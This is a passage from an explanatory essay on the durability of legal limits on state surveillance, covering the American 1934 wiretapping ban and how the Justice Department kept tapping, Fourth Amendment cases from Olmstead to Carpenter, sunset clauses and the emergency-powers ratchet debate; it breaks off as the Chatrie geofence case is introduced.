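# How long legal limits on state surveillance have lasted

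## What counts as a legal limit on surveillance, and how to judge whether it lasted

Surveillance law governs when a state may intercept people's communications, collect records about them, or identify them by their faces or fingerprints. Much of it grants powers to police and intelligence agencies. The rest sets legal limits, which are binding rules that forbid a form of surveillance or allow it only on stated conditions. The best-known condition is a warrant, a judge's prior authorisation for a search, based on stated evidence and limited in scope. Legislatures and courts have set limits on wiretapping since the 1920s, and later added limits on stored records and biometric databases.

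A limit is durable to the extent that it stays in force and still constrains what officials do. It can easily meet one condition without the other. A ban can remain law for decades while the police tap phones anyway. An agency can also keep following a rule that its head could cancel tomorrow.

### Basic terms

Content is what people say or write to each other, and metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. If a woman phones a cancer clinic, the conversation is content and the line on her phone bill is metadata, though a stranger could guess a good deal from the bill. Many legal systems protect content more strictly, and encryption has widened the gap in practice. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company handed over only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to *The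 restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Signal does not hold readable copies of its users' messages, while an email provider that holds the keys to its customers' mail could hand over far more.

Targeted surveillance starts from a suspect, as when detectives tap an alleged drug dealer's phone. Even a targeted tap catches innocent people who talk to the suspect, such as relatives. Bulk collection means gathering the communications or records of many people without suspecting each of them. For example, an agency might take a phone company's entire call log and look for suspects afterwards.

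Data retention is a legal duty on telecom and internet companies to store customers' metadata in case the state wants it. A mobile operator, for example, might have to keep every customer's call records for a year, including those of people who will never interest the police. The European Union imposed such a duty in 2006, and its Court of Justice annulled it in 2014.

Biometric surveillance means identifying or tracking people by bodily traits such as face, fingerprint or DNA. Legislators have mostly tried to restrict uses such as police cameras that compare every face passing a railway station with a watchlist, rather than phones that unlock by matching their owner's face to a stored template.

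### Six kinds of instrument

Limits come in several legal forms, and the form settles who can take the limit away.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional provision | A founding assembly, or later a supermajority of legislators, sometimes with states or voters | The same amending body; judges can also narrow its meaning | Courts, in some countries a special constitutional court |
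| Statute | The legislature | Any later legislature, usually by ordinary majority | Courts, prosecutors, regulators |
| Court doctrine | Judges, in deciding cases | A higher court, or the same court later; legislators too, if the doctrine only interprets a statute | Lower courts, for example by excluding evidence |
| Treaty | Governments, usually with their legislatures' consent | Each state for itself, by withdrawing; all parties together, by amendment | An international court where one exists, and domestic courts |
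| Executive rule | A president, minister or agency head | The same office-holder or a successor, sometimes in secret | The agency's own lawyers and inspectors, and outside overseers |
| Court-supervised settlement | The parties to a lawsuit, with a judge's approval | The judge, usually at a party's request; some settlements lapse on a set date | The judge, who can hold a party in contempt |

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to remove than an ordinary statute, for example by placing it in a constitution or treaty. Its strength varies a lot between countries. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, whereas in Britain, which has no codified constitution, a bare majority in Parliament can repeal almost any law. A state can leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice once it has been a party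 for five years. Entrenchment protects only the text of a rule. The last column of the table matters at least as much, because a constitutional right that no court will hear a case about may bind officials less than a settlement overseen by an attentive judge.

### How limits fail

Repeal is the easiest failure to put a date on, because a legislature votes for it in public. Widening exceptions are harder to see, because the rule stays in force but covers less. Often the cause is a national security exception, which is a clause or ruling that frees security agencies from a limit that binds other officials. For example, the police may still need a warrant for a wiretap that an intelligence service can run without one.

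Reinterpretation weakens a limit by narrowing the meaning of its words without changing the text. Suppose a statute forbids an agency to "acquire" citizens' messages without a warrant, and the agency's lawyers decide that it acquires a message only when an analyst opens it. The agency can then store all of those messages without a warrant. If the lawyers' opinion is classified, nobody outside can contest it.

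A secret breach is surveillance that violates a limit and that officials hide from the courts or legislature meant to enforce it. For instance, the New York Times revealed in December 2005 that President George W. Bush had authorised the National Security Agency to spy on people inside the United States without following the procedures Congress had set.

Displacement means obtaining the same information by a method, supplier or agency that the limit does not cover, such as by buying it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* recounts that more than 25 American civil society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to close what they call the data broker loophole, under which the government buys personal information from companies that collect and resell it. Officials who do this do not break the rule on searches, so displacement rarely shows up in a count of violations.

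Last, a limit can lose the body that enforces it, even though its wording stays the same. This happens when a government leaves the seats on an oversight board empty or withdraws from the court that used to hear complaints.

One failure often leads to another. For example, reporters expose a secret breach, and the legislature responds by widening an exception to make the practice lawful.

### The questions for each case

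Six questions follow from this, and each of the nine cases has to answer them.

1. Is the text still in force? This is the easy one, and taken alone it flatters a limit that officials ignore.
2. Did practice obey it? The evidence comes from court findings, inspectors' reports, leaks and declassified files, and it usually arrives years late.
3. Did it survive an emergency, such as a war or a terrorist attack? A limit that has known only quiet years has not had much of a test.
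4. Did it survive a change of government? A new party in power need not mean a new policy. An expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Extending Patriot Act Powers* was unsurprised that the Obama administration pressed to renew surveillance powers from the Bush years.
5. How did breaches come to light? A limit whose violations surface only through leakers depends on people who risk prison.
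6. Did the state then punish the breach or legalise it? Legalising it teaches officials that they can act first and get permission later.

### Do emergency powers ratchet upwards?

Much has been written on the third question. The pessimistic position goes back to the economic historian Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to the economics website Econlib, Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Each time, it took on new powers and gave up many of them when the crisis ended, but never returned to where it had started. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. Econlib sees the same pattern in the growth of surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs says that opportunists inside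 and outside the state drive the ratchet, playing different parts in each phase of a crisis.

The figures usually cited for the ratchet measure the size of government, which is a poor guide to surveillance. The Independent Institute's summary of the book puts the US government of the 1980s at three to six times its 1900 size by conventional measures. But a later essay from the institute counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, while the population more than doubled. The number of federal employees per person therefore fell over the same decades in which the government became able to store billions of phone records. Testing the ratchet on surveillance requires tracking specific powers and limits.

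The best-known case against the ratchet, the idea that limits relaxed in an emergency never tighten again, is *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), by the law professors Posner and Vermeule. The paper defends the view that courts should relax constitutional limits during an emergency, which would be harder to defend if the ratchet were real. Posner and Vermeule mainly object that nobody has explained what lets executive power rise in a crisis and then stops it falling. They also think the ratchet relies on implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the changes, who could presumably see it coming. They suggest that the long rise of executive power more plausibly reflects technology and demography than a string of emergencies, and that believers in the ratchet overlook a possible trend the other way, the growth of individual rights.

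Looser versions of the theory did lack a mechanism, but American law supplies a possible one. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel a power it has granted only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. As Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Congress therefore needs two-thirds of both houses to take back a power that the president wants to keep. Lauenroth quotes the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who called the result a "ratchet-and-lock scheme". The president reads a vague statute broadly, the courts defer to that reading, and the president can then veto attempts to reverse it. Weitzman (2021) finds that the same obstacle applies to declared national emergencies, which majorities in both houses can no longer end on their own.

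Inertia has the same effect. In the 1970s, before *Chadha*, a Senate committee searched the US Code and found 470 provisions giving the president emergency powers, along with four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect, according to an essay on the history site Bunk.

This answers part of the objection, because a veto explains why a power persists once a president has it. But it does not show that each emergency adds new powers to the existing ones, and a veto would equally protect a limit that a president liked. The explanation also applies only to systems with a strong veto, so a ratchet in Britain or Germany would need another cause.

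Scholars disagree partly about whether ratchets are bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) credit American emergencies with the emancipation of the slaves and with social security. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they deny that democracy is more likely to fail in an emergency than in normal times. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. That question is reasonable but separate from durability, since a limit that did not last may have deserved to fail. The record of a particular limit can settle only whether it gave way in the emergency and whether anyone restored it afterwards.

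### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is one possible remedy for powers that outlast the emergencies they were created for, and it counts as a legal limit when attached to a surveillance power.

The case for sunsets is that a power expires unless legislators renew it, whereas under permanent law it continues until they repeal it. A sunset also leaves the president no repeal bill to veto. Lauenroth gives the example of the 2002 authorisation for the use of force against Iraq, which the House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal in 2021. The Senate never voted, so the authorisation stayed. Had it been due to expire that year, the same 268 members could have ended it by refusing to renew it. They might not have voted the same way, however, if the power had been a counterterrorism power still in use, because letting one lapse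 is politically harder than repealing an old war authorisation. Lauenroth accepts that pressure to renew an expiring authorisation for the wider war on terror would have been overwhelming, and the hope is that Congress would have narrowed it when renewing it.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunsets help to entrench the mistakes they are supposed to correct. On this account, worried legislators accept a harsh law because it is temporary, then renew it because the world has not changed as they expected and the president still dominates counterterrorism policy. Lauenroth replies that this confuses correlation with cause, because frightened legislatures overreach with or without an end date. The war authorisations of 2001 and 2002, for example, had no end date. Overreach therefore does not need a sunset, but a sunset may still make it easier.

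In the one experiment on that point, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law. They also varied whether the law leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. So Berman's bargain seems to work on some people. But the result applies only loosely to a Congress frightened by a terrorist attack, because the subjects were members of the public who were not responding to an attack, and the laws concerned drug overdoses and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

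The history of the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed weeks after the 2001 attacks, offers evidence for both sides of the debate over expiry dates. Several of the act's main powers were to expire at the end of 2005. Walker (2003) noted in *Sunrise, Sunset* that by April 2003 Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch were already trying to repeal the expiry dates. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* recounts that Congress eventually made all but three of the expiring provisions permanent, and that when those three came up again in 2009, it put a short extension in a defence spending bill and then renewed them for a year without changes. Those renewals look routine, but in 2015 Congress let the remaining provisions lapse. First Branch Forecast's *Sunsetting the Politics of Terror* (2015) took the lapse as proof that Congress was working properly, because the sunset had put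 the burden on those who wanted the power.

2015 differed from 2009 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the existence of bulk phone-record collection under one of those provisions in 2013. In Lauenroth's account, Section 702, an American power to collect foreigners' communications without an individual court order for each target, fits the same pattern. Congress renewed it in 2012 without major revision, but added privacy safeguards in the next two renewals, after disclosures of compliance failures at the National Security Agency and then of abuses at the FBI. Lauenroth concedes that leaks and investigations, more than approaching deadlines, have started this century's prominent debates. Three renewals are limited evidence, but they suggest that a sunset gives Congress an occasion to respond to a scandal, and that without a scandal, renewal tends to be a formality.

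Lauenroth also notes that the two renewals with safeguards fell just short of a two-thirds majority in each house, and infers that a president could have blocked the safeguards with a veto if they had been in a separate bill. That inference is shaky because the votes were on a package that also renewed the power, and some of the members who voted no may have wanted stricter safeguards.

Surveillance may not stop on the day a sunset takes effect. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the law's transition rules let collection continue under existing court approval for up to a year after that approval was given, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

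### What nine cases cannot show

The nine cases are not a random sample. They are famous because people fought over them, so they probably under-represent limits that officials quietly obeyed for fifty years and limits that ended without anyone noticing. The failure rate among them is therefore not an estimate for surveillance law in general.

Most of them also come from democracies, with Russia as the main exception. That affects the evidence as well as the outcomes. Breaches come to light through courts, journalists and legislative inquiries, so a country where these are strong will have a longer list of known breaches than one where nobody can investigate. A clean record may mean that officials obeyed the limit, or that they hid their breaches well.

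A five-year-old ban on police facial recognition may not have faced an emergency or a hostile government, so its survival so far is little evidence of whether it will last another twenty years. Officials also sometimes keep to a limit because they lack the money or technology to do what it forbids. Their compliance is better evidence that the limit works if they had both the means and a reason to break it.

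## The American wiretapping ban of 1934

Congress banned wiretapping in 1934, when federal agents already knew how to tap telephones and had many reasons to do so. The ban therefore tested whether a legal limit could restrain them. It stayed in force for 34 years, but the Justice Department authorised wiretaps throughout, except for about ten weeks in 1940.

### Olmstead v. United States

The wiretapping ban followed a case about bootleggers. During Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, a man named Olmstead ran a liquor-smuggling business in Seattle with at least 50 workers, two seagoing ships and an office that took orders by phone. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), four federal prohibition officers listened in to calls for months. They attached small wires to the phone lines in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the smugglers'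 homes, without trespassing on the defendants' property.

The defendants argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the amendment protects persons, houses, papers and effects, which are all material things, and that the officers had only listened, without entering a house or taking an object. He said that telephone wires were no more part of a man's house than the highways outside it, and that anyone who installs a telephone means to send his voice to people elsewhere. The Court had earlier protected sealed letters, but Taft said that was different because the government took charge of the mail and not of phone calls. He added that Congress was free to make intercepted calls inadmissible in federal trials.

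Justice Brandeis saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a phone call, and thought tapping was if anything worse than opening mail, because it exposes everyone who calls the suspect or whom the suspect calls. The amendment's drafters had known only physical ways of obtaining a person's secrets, and he argued that their words had to cover later methods too, or the right would be lost in practice. He also pointed out that wiretapping was a crime in Washington state, so the prosecution depended on crimes by federal officers. Justice Holmes, also dissenting, called the wiretapping "dirty business".

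The officers in *Olmstead* worked for the Treasury, while Justice Department investigators were forbidden to wiretap. *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance* (1976), a staff report for the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, traces that rule to 1924, when Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone found wiretapping "unethical". In 1930 the prohibition agents moved from the Treasury to the Justice Department, and Attorney General William Mitchell decided that he could not run one bureau that tapped and another that did not. In 1931 he ended the ban by letting both tap in serious cases, with approval from senior officials.

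### Section 605 and the Nardone cases

In section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, Congress forbade anyone "not being authorized by the sender" to "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its "existence, contents, substance, purport, effect, or meaning" to any person. Breaking this rule was a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the section's wording in *Weiss v. United States* (1939).

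Much of what followed depended on the word "and". The clause closely resembles one in the Radio Act of 1927, which Brandeis had quoted in a footnote to his dissent in *Olmstead*. Requiring both interception and disclosure makes sense for radio, because anyone with a receiver can pick up a signal and the harm comes from passing it on, but on a phone line the listening is itself the intrusion. The same footnote quotes a 1918 law that made it a crime to tap a telephone line without authority while the government was running the telephone system. Congress therefore already knew how to ban tapping outright when it chose different wording in 1934.

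The courts first applied section 605 to federal agents in the case of Frank Nardone and three other alcohol smugglers. At their trial, an investigator read out excerpts from 72 tapped conversations, according to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*. According to *Lee v. Florida* (1968), the government argued that the section should not cover federal agents because Congress was unlikely to have meant to hamper the detection of crime. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), which kept tapped conversations out of federal criminal trials.

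Prosecutors retried the smugglers and won again, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions a second time. Its ruling, *Nardone v. United States* (1939), also barred evidence that agents found by using what they had overheard. If agents learned a warehouse's address from a tap, for example, prosecutors could no longer use the alcohol seized there. But the defendant first had to prove that a tap had taken place, which is hard when the tap is secret.

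Judges kept enforcing this rule for decades. In *Benanti v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to taps that state officers had placed as state law allowed.

### How the executive kept tapping

The *Nardone* rulings settled what prosecutors could do with a tap but left open whether an agent broke the law by tapping a line and telling only his boss. The Justice Department decided that he did not. It argued that the offence required both interception and disclosure, so interception alone was legal, and that reporting the contents to other federal officials did not count as disclosure.

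The first step follows the text. The second is harder to accept, because the section forbade disclosure to "any person", which includes an agent's supervisor. Francis Biddle, who became attorney general in 1941, defended it by arguing that no court had defined disclosure, and he told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that he would keep to this reading until one did. The promise carried little risk, because judges normally considered a tap only when prosecutors tried to use it, and by then somebody had disclosed it. In *Benanti*, 16 years later, the justices still needed to say only that the violation had occurred "if not earlier, at least upon disclosure to the jury".

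On 15 March 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson banned all wiretapping by the FBI and restored the old passage in its manual that called the practice unethical. Edward Levi, attorney general in the 1970s, thought the second *Nardone* ruling and public concern might explain the order.

On 21 May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt overrode Jackson in a confidential memorandum. Roosevelt agreed that wiretapping in ordinary times was almost bound to lead to abuses, but he was convinced that the Supreme Court had never meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national defence. He wrote that it would be too late to act once saboteurs had struck. He authorised Jackson to approve taps, case by case, on people suspected of subversive activities, including suspected spies. He told Jackson to keep the taps to a minimum and "limit them insofar as possible to aliens".

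Roosevelt's legal reasoning was weak, because the Court had been interpreting an act of Congress and he pointed to nothing in the act that exempted national defence. But his memorandum set its own limit, which was the main written restraint on FBI wiretapping for six years.

In July 1946, Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew Roosevelt's wiretapping authorisation. Clark quoted from Roosevelt's memorandum but left out the sentence limiting wiretaps to a minimum and, as far as possible, to aliens. He also asked for a new power to tap in "cases vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman signed, and the limit disappeared. In 1950 a White House aide, George Elsey, compared the two documents and told Truman what Clark had left out. Truman's staff drafted an order restoring Roosevelt's terms, but Truman never issued it. The Church Committee's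 staff could not establish why, but concluded that he had probably widened the policy in 1946 without meaning to.

Jackson's ban formally remained in force until March 1962, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy rescinded it, explaining that the rules should reflect the practice since May 1940. For almost 22 years, attorneys general had approved wiretaps despite the department's written order against them.

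### How many taps

Levi gave the Senate the FBI's yearly totals in November 1975, and they appear in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*, a volume of its hearings. The microphones in the table are bugs hidden in rooms.

| Year | Wiretaps | Microphones | Year | Wiretaps | Microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6 | 6 | 1954 | 322 | 99 |
| 1941 | 67 | 25 | 1955 | 214 | 102 |
| 1942 | 304 | 88 | 1956 | 164 | 71 |
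| 1943 | 475 | 193 | 1957 | 173 | 73 |
| 1944 | 517 | 198 | 1958 | 166 | 70 |
| 1945 | 519 | 186 | 1959 | 120 | 75 |
| 1946 | 364 | 84 | 1960 | 115 | 74 |
| 1947 | 374 | 81 | 1961 | 140 | 85 |
| 1948 | 416 | 67 | 1962 | 198 | 100 |
| 1949 | 471 | 75 | 1963 | 244 | 83 |
| 1950 | 270 | 61 | 1964 | 260 | 106 |
| 1951 | 285 | 75 | 1965 | 233 | 67 |
| 1952 | 285 | 63 | 1966 | 174 | 10 |
| 1953 | 300 | 52 | 1967 | 113 | 0 |

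These figures cover the FBI alone. They also overstate the number of separate taps, because the department counted a tap in every year it ran, and counted it again if agents removed and reinstalled it.

The number of national security wiretaps peaked in 1945, was almost as high in 1949, a year of peace, and fell sharply in 1950, the year the Korean War began. Shane (2014) writes in *The NSA and the Legal Regime for Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the government expanded these wiretaps from Roosevelt's presidency to Nixon's, which is true of the official grounds for them but not of their number.

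Section 605 probably had little to do with the later decline. By the early 1960s Hoover had set his own limit of about 80 taps and bugs at a time. In the mid-1960s he told officials to halve the number in operation because, according to one of his senior officials, he feared that a Senate subcommittee might look into the FBI's use of them.

Limits on wiretapping shifted some surveillance to hidden microphones. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942) the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 605 did not apply when agents used a device on the wall of the next room to overhear a man speaking into his telephone. The Justice Department's internal rules also required the attorney general to approve each wiretap but not each microphone. In 1952 Attorney General McGrath refused to authorise bugs that required trespass. A later attorney general, Herbert Brownell, reversed this in 1954 and wrote that national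 security might compel "unrestricted use" of them. An agent who wanted to avoid a formal request for a tap could often plant a bug instead, until the department adopted the same approval procedure for both in 1965.

### Why excluding the evidence did not stop the tapping

Taft had suggested in 1928 that Congress could protect phone calls by making intercepts inadmissible in court, and in the *Nardone* rulings the Supreme Court read section 605 as doing that. The remedy suits cases like Olmstead's, where officers tap to get a conviction, because they have less reason to tap if courts will throw out the evidence.

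Excluding wiretap evidence from trials does not hinder an agent who wants to learn whom a suspected spy meets and has no plan to arrest anyone. Exclusion may even have weakened oversight, because judges were unlikely to hear of taps that prosecutors could not use. The rule did hurt the government when it wanted to try spies, and Attorney General Brownell complained in 1954 that wiretapping had made some espionage cases impossible to prosecute. But the Justice Department responded by asking Congress to change the law, and kept tapping in the meantime.

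The section also made illegal interception a crime, which should have been the stronger deterrent. But the Justice Department was responsible for bringing charges, and its head was approving the taps.

Congress knew about the wiretapping and could have closed the gap by deleting a few words from the law. In March 1941 Jackson, a year after his own ban, wrote to a member of the House Judiciary Committee that anyone could tap a telephone "with no risk of penalty" as long as they did not disclose what they heard. Later that year the union leader Harry Bridges discovered that he was under surveillance, and Biddle publicly confirmed that FBI agents tapped phones in espionage, sabotage and kidnapping cases. The government's general reinterpretation of the law was therefore public, although Roosevelt's memorandum and the names of the targets were secret.

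Bills to authorise national security wiretapping came before Congress in 1940 and 1941 with Roosevelt's support, but none became law. The closest attempt came in 1954, when Brownell asked for power to tap without a warrant. The House Judiciary Committee agreed, but the full House amended the bill to require one. The Justice Department then withheld its support, and the Senate never formally considered the bill. The department was better off under its own reading of the old ban than under a new law that required warrants. Members who disliked wiretapping presumably did not want to repeal the one statute against it. The text of the ban therefore survived largely because neither side could get the replacement it wanted.

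In another programme, three telegraph companies gave the government their customers' international telegrams. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured the companies that they would face no criminal liability for this, at least while Truman's administration lasted. He also told them that Congress would consider a law to permit it, but nobody introduced one. The companies kept handing over telegrams until 1975. The programme stayed secret for almost 30 years, until senators investigated it. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* found that it had violated section 605.

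### The defence of wiretapping

Officials argued that spies and saboteurs used telephones and that the country could not wait for them to act. Brownell told Congress in 1954 that Communists had stopped carrying membership cards, so their calls were one of the few ways left to identify them. He opposed warrants because court clerks and stenographers might leak the applications.

Soviet espionage was a real threat. The FBI uncovered several Soviet spy networks during the Cold War, according to the history magazine Origins, and even the Church Committee's staff accepted that electronic surveillance had produced important leads against foreign spies. This is a good argument for a law with an exception for espionage, which Roosevelt and Jackson did request, but a weaker one for acting as if Congress had already passed such a law. It also doesn't justify everything the FBI did. Hoover reported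 in 1961 that agents were also planting microphones against organised crime, and by Origins's count the bureau eventually ran eight wiretaps and 16 bugs on Martin Luther King.

### Emergency and change of government

The ban did not hold in an emergency. The department treated tapping itself as forbidden only during Jackson's halt, which ended 18 months before the United States entered the Second World War and was not restored afterward. In 1946 Clark cited the "present troubled period" and rising crime, and the official grounds for tapping became wider than they had been during the war. The number of taps fell to 115 in 1960, which resembles the partial retreat in Higgs's ratchet, but the starting point is uncertain because the figures begin in 1940, the year of Jackson's halt. The exclusion of wiretap evidence, which judges controlled, remained intact through both the war and the early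 Cold War.

Changes of government made little difference to the practice. Between 1940 and 1968 the presidency changed hands four times and party twice, and each administration relied on earlier approvals. When Hoover asked in 1955 whether President Eisenhower, a Republican, should confirm the policy, Brownell replied that Roosevelt's approval was enough. President Johnson narrowed the grounds to national security in 1965, but he did so by executive directive, which a successor could have withdrawn. The arrangement ended after the Supreme Court overruled *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967) and Congress passed a statute in 1968 that required warrants for wiretaps in criminal cases.

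## The Fourth Amendment from wiretaps to phone location data

The Fourth Amendment has had the same wording since 1791. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows a warrant only if there is probable cause, which means good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and only if the warrant describes what officers may search and seize. Most arguments about surveillance are about what counts as a "search", because officers who are not searching need no warrant. The Supreme Court has reinterpreted that word several times since *Olmstead*, sometimes expanding the amendment's protection and sometimes narrowing it.

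### Berger and Katz

The Court decided two eavesdropping cases in 1967. In the first, a New York jury had convicted Ralph Berger of conspiring to bribe state liquor officials, partly on recordings from microphones that investigators had hidden in two offices. The investigators had a judge's order, as a state statute required, but in *Berger v. New York* the Court struck down the statute, which did not require investigators to name a particular crime or describe the conversations they were after. An order could run for two months, and investigators could extend it without new evidence. They did not have to stop once they had what they wanted, and nobody had to tell the target afterwards.

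*Katz v. United States* followed in December. Charles Katz had phoned in bets from a public booth in Los Angeles, and FBI agents without a warrant recorded about 18 minutes of his side of the calls with a device fixed to the outside of the booth. Under *Olmstead* this was not a search, because the agents had not entered the booth. The Court ruled seven to one that it was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The agents had been careful to record only Katz, but the Court held that limits on the search had to come from a judge.

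Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion. Under that test, officers conduct a search when they intrude on something a person expects to keep private, as long as society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The test's weakness is that judges have to decide what society accepts without an agreed way of finding out. The test brought a phone booth under the amendment's protection in 1967, and nine years later the Court used it to exclude bank records.

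### Title III

In June 1968 Congress passed a crime act whose Title III turned the objections in *Berger* into conditions for a wiretap order:

- A senior Justice Department official must approve each federal application.
- The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a crime on the statute's list, and that the tap will pick up conversations about it.
- Investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.
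- An order lasts at most 30 days, though a judge can extend it on a fresh showing.
- Agents must try not to record unrelated conversations.
- The people named in the order must normally receive notice within 90 days of the tap's end.

Title III also fixed the main flaw in the 1934 ban by making it a crime to intercept a call without authority, whether or not the listener tells anyone. Victims can sue, and courts exclude the evidence.

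Judges hardly ever refuse a wiretap application. They turned down eight of the 30,694 applications that federal and state investigators made between 2005 and 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*. Judges may approve applications with little scrutiny, or prosecutors may seldom file weak ones, since each federal application needs high-level approval and the average tap cost $92,963 in 2025. The refusal rate is consistent with both explanations, and it excludes applications that a prosecutor rewrote or dropped after a judge raised doubts.

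The number of taps is a better measure of how tightly the law constrains investigators. Judges authorised 1,735 in 2025, down from 2,297 in 2024 and 4,148 in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Much of the latest fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog the year before. These are small numbers for a country of more than 330 million people, although they leave out intelligence wiretaps. But the 30-day limit is less strict than it appears, because judges can extend it. They granted 1,242 extensions in 2025, and the office's *Wiretap Report 2024* records a drugs tap in Queens, New York, that ran for 683 days after 24 extensions.

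Wiretaps have also become less useful. In 486 of the taps reported for 2025, officials encountered encryption they could not break. An investigator who cannot read a suspect's messages has more reason to seek the metadata, which the law protects less.

### The Keith case

*Katz* had left open whether taps for national security needed a warrant, and Title III stated that it did not limit the president's power to protect the country. The Nixon administration took this as permission for warrantless national security taps. In a case about the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, it emerged that agents had overheard one of the defendants on a tap that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the recordings. The government challenged the order all the way to the Supreme Court, whose decision, *United States v.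 United States District Court* (1972), is usually called *Keith*.

The government argued that judges did not understand domestic security and that warrant applications would leak. The Court rejected both arguments without dissent. Justice Powell, a Nixon appointee who had joined the Court that January, wrote that judges routinely handle difficult matters and can keep secrets. He thought warrants were especially important in security cases because officials may easily mistake political dissent for a threat, and people who fear a wiretap speak less freely.

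After the ruling, Attorney General Richard Kleindienst ordered an end to the taps that conflicted with it, and the government dropped the bombing charges rather than disclose its recordings. But the Court expressly declined to rule on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. It also invited Congress to write looser warrant rules for domestic security cases. Congress has never done so, and investigators of purely domestic groups must still meet the conditions of Title III. The gap left for foreign surveillance was much larger in practice, and Congress tried to regulate it with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

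### The third-party doctrine

The Court removed protection from records while it was strengthening protection for conversations. Mitch Miller, like Olmstead, was in the untaxed liquor business. Treasury agents obtained his cheques and deposit slips from two banks using subpoenas, which are demands for documents that need no probable cause. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held that this was not a search, because Miller had voluntarily given the information to his banks and so had taken the risk that they would pass it on. But a 1970 statute required banks to keep copies of their customers' cheques, so his choice was narrower than the Court's reasoning suggests.

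*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the rule to telephones. A man robbed a woman in Baltimore and then made threatening calls to her. The police suspected Michael Smith and, without a warrant, asked the phone company to log the numbers dialled from his home. The Court ruled five to three that callers cannot expect the numbers they dial to stay private, because they give those numbers to the company to place the call. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that people who need a telephone have little choice about sharing the numbers.

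The two cases established the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a business. In 1979 the doctrine exposed bank statements and lists of phone numbers. It then came to cover more of people's lives without any further ruling, as they moved their diaries, photographs and shopping onto companies' computers. Congress added some protection by statute. From 1978 bank customers were usually entitled to notice when a federal agency asked for their records, and from 1986 the police needed a court order to log dialled numbers. But a judge must grant that order whenever a government lawyer certifies that the numbers are relevant to an investigation.

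### Jones and Carpenter

Location tracking made the justices reconsider. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, after their warrant expired, and followed the car for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but for different reasons. The majority relied on the officers' physical intrusion on the car. Chief Justice Taft had used similar reasoning in *Olmstead* to reach the opposite result. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that long-term tracking invades privacy even if nobody touches the car.

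That view prevailed in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators of a string of robberies had used court orders, which required less than probable cause, to obtain records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, declined to apply the third-party doctrine. He reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers, and that people cannot avoid creating them unless they give up their phones. The decision covered requests for seven days of records or more. It did not decide whether the same rule applied to shorter periods or to requests for records of every phone near a given place, and it did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

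### Chatrie v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) took up both questions in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. In May 2019 a gunman took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Video showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant was directed at Google, whose optional Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and was receiving more than 11,000 a year by 2020.

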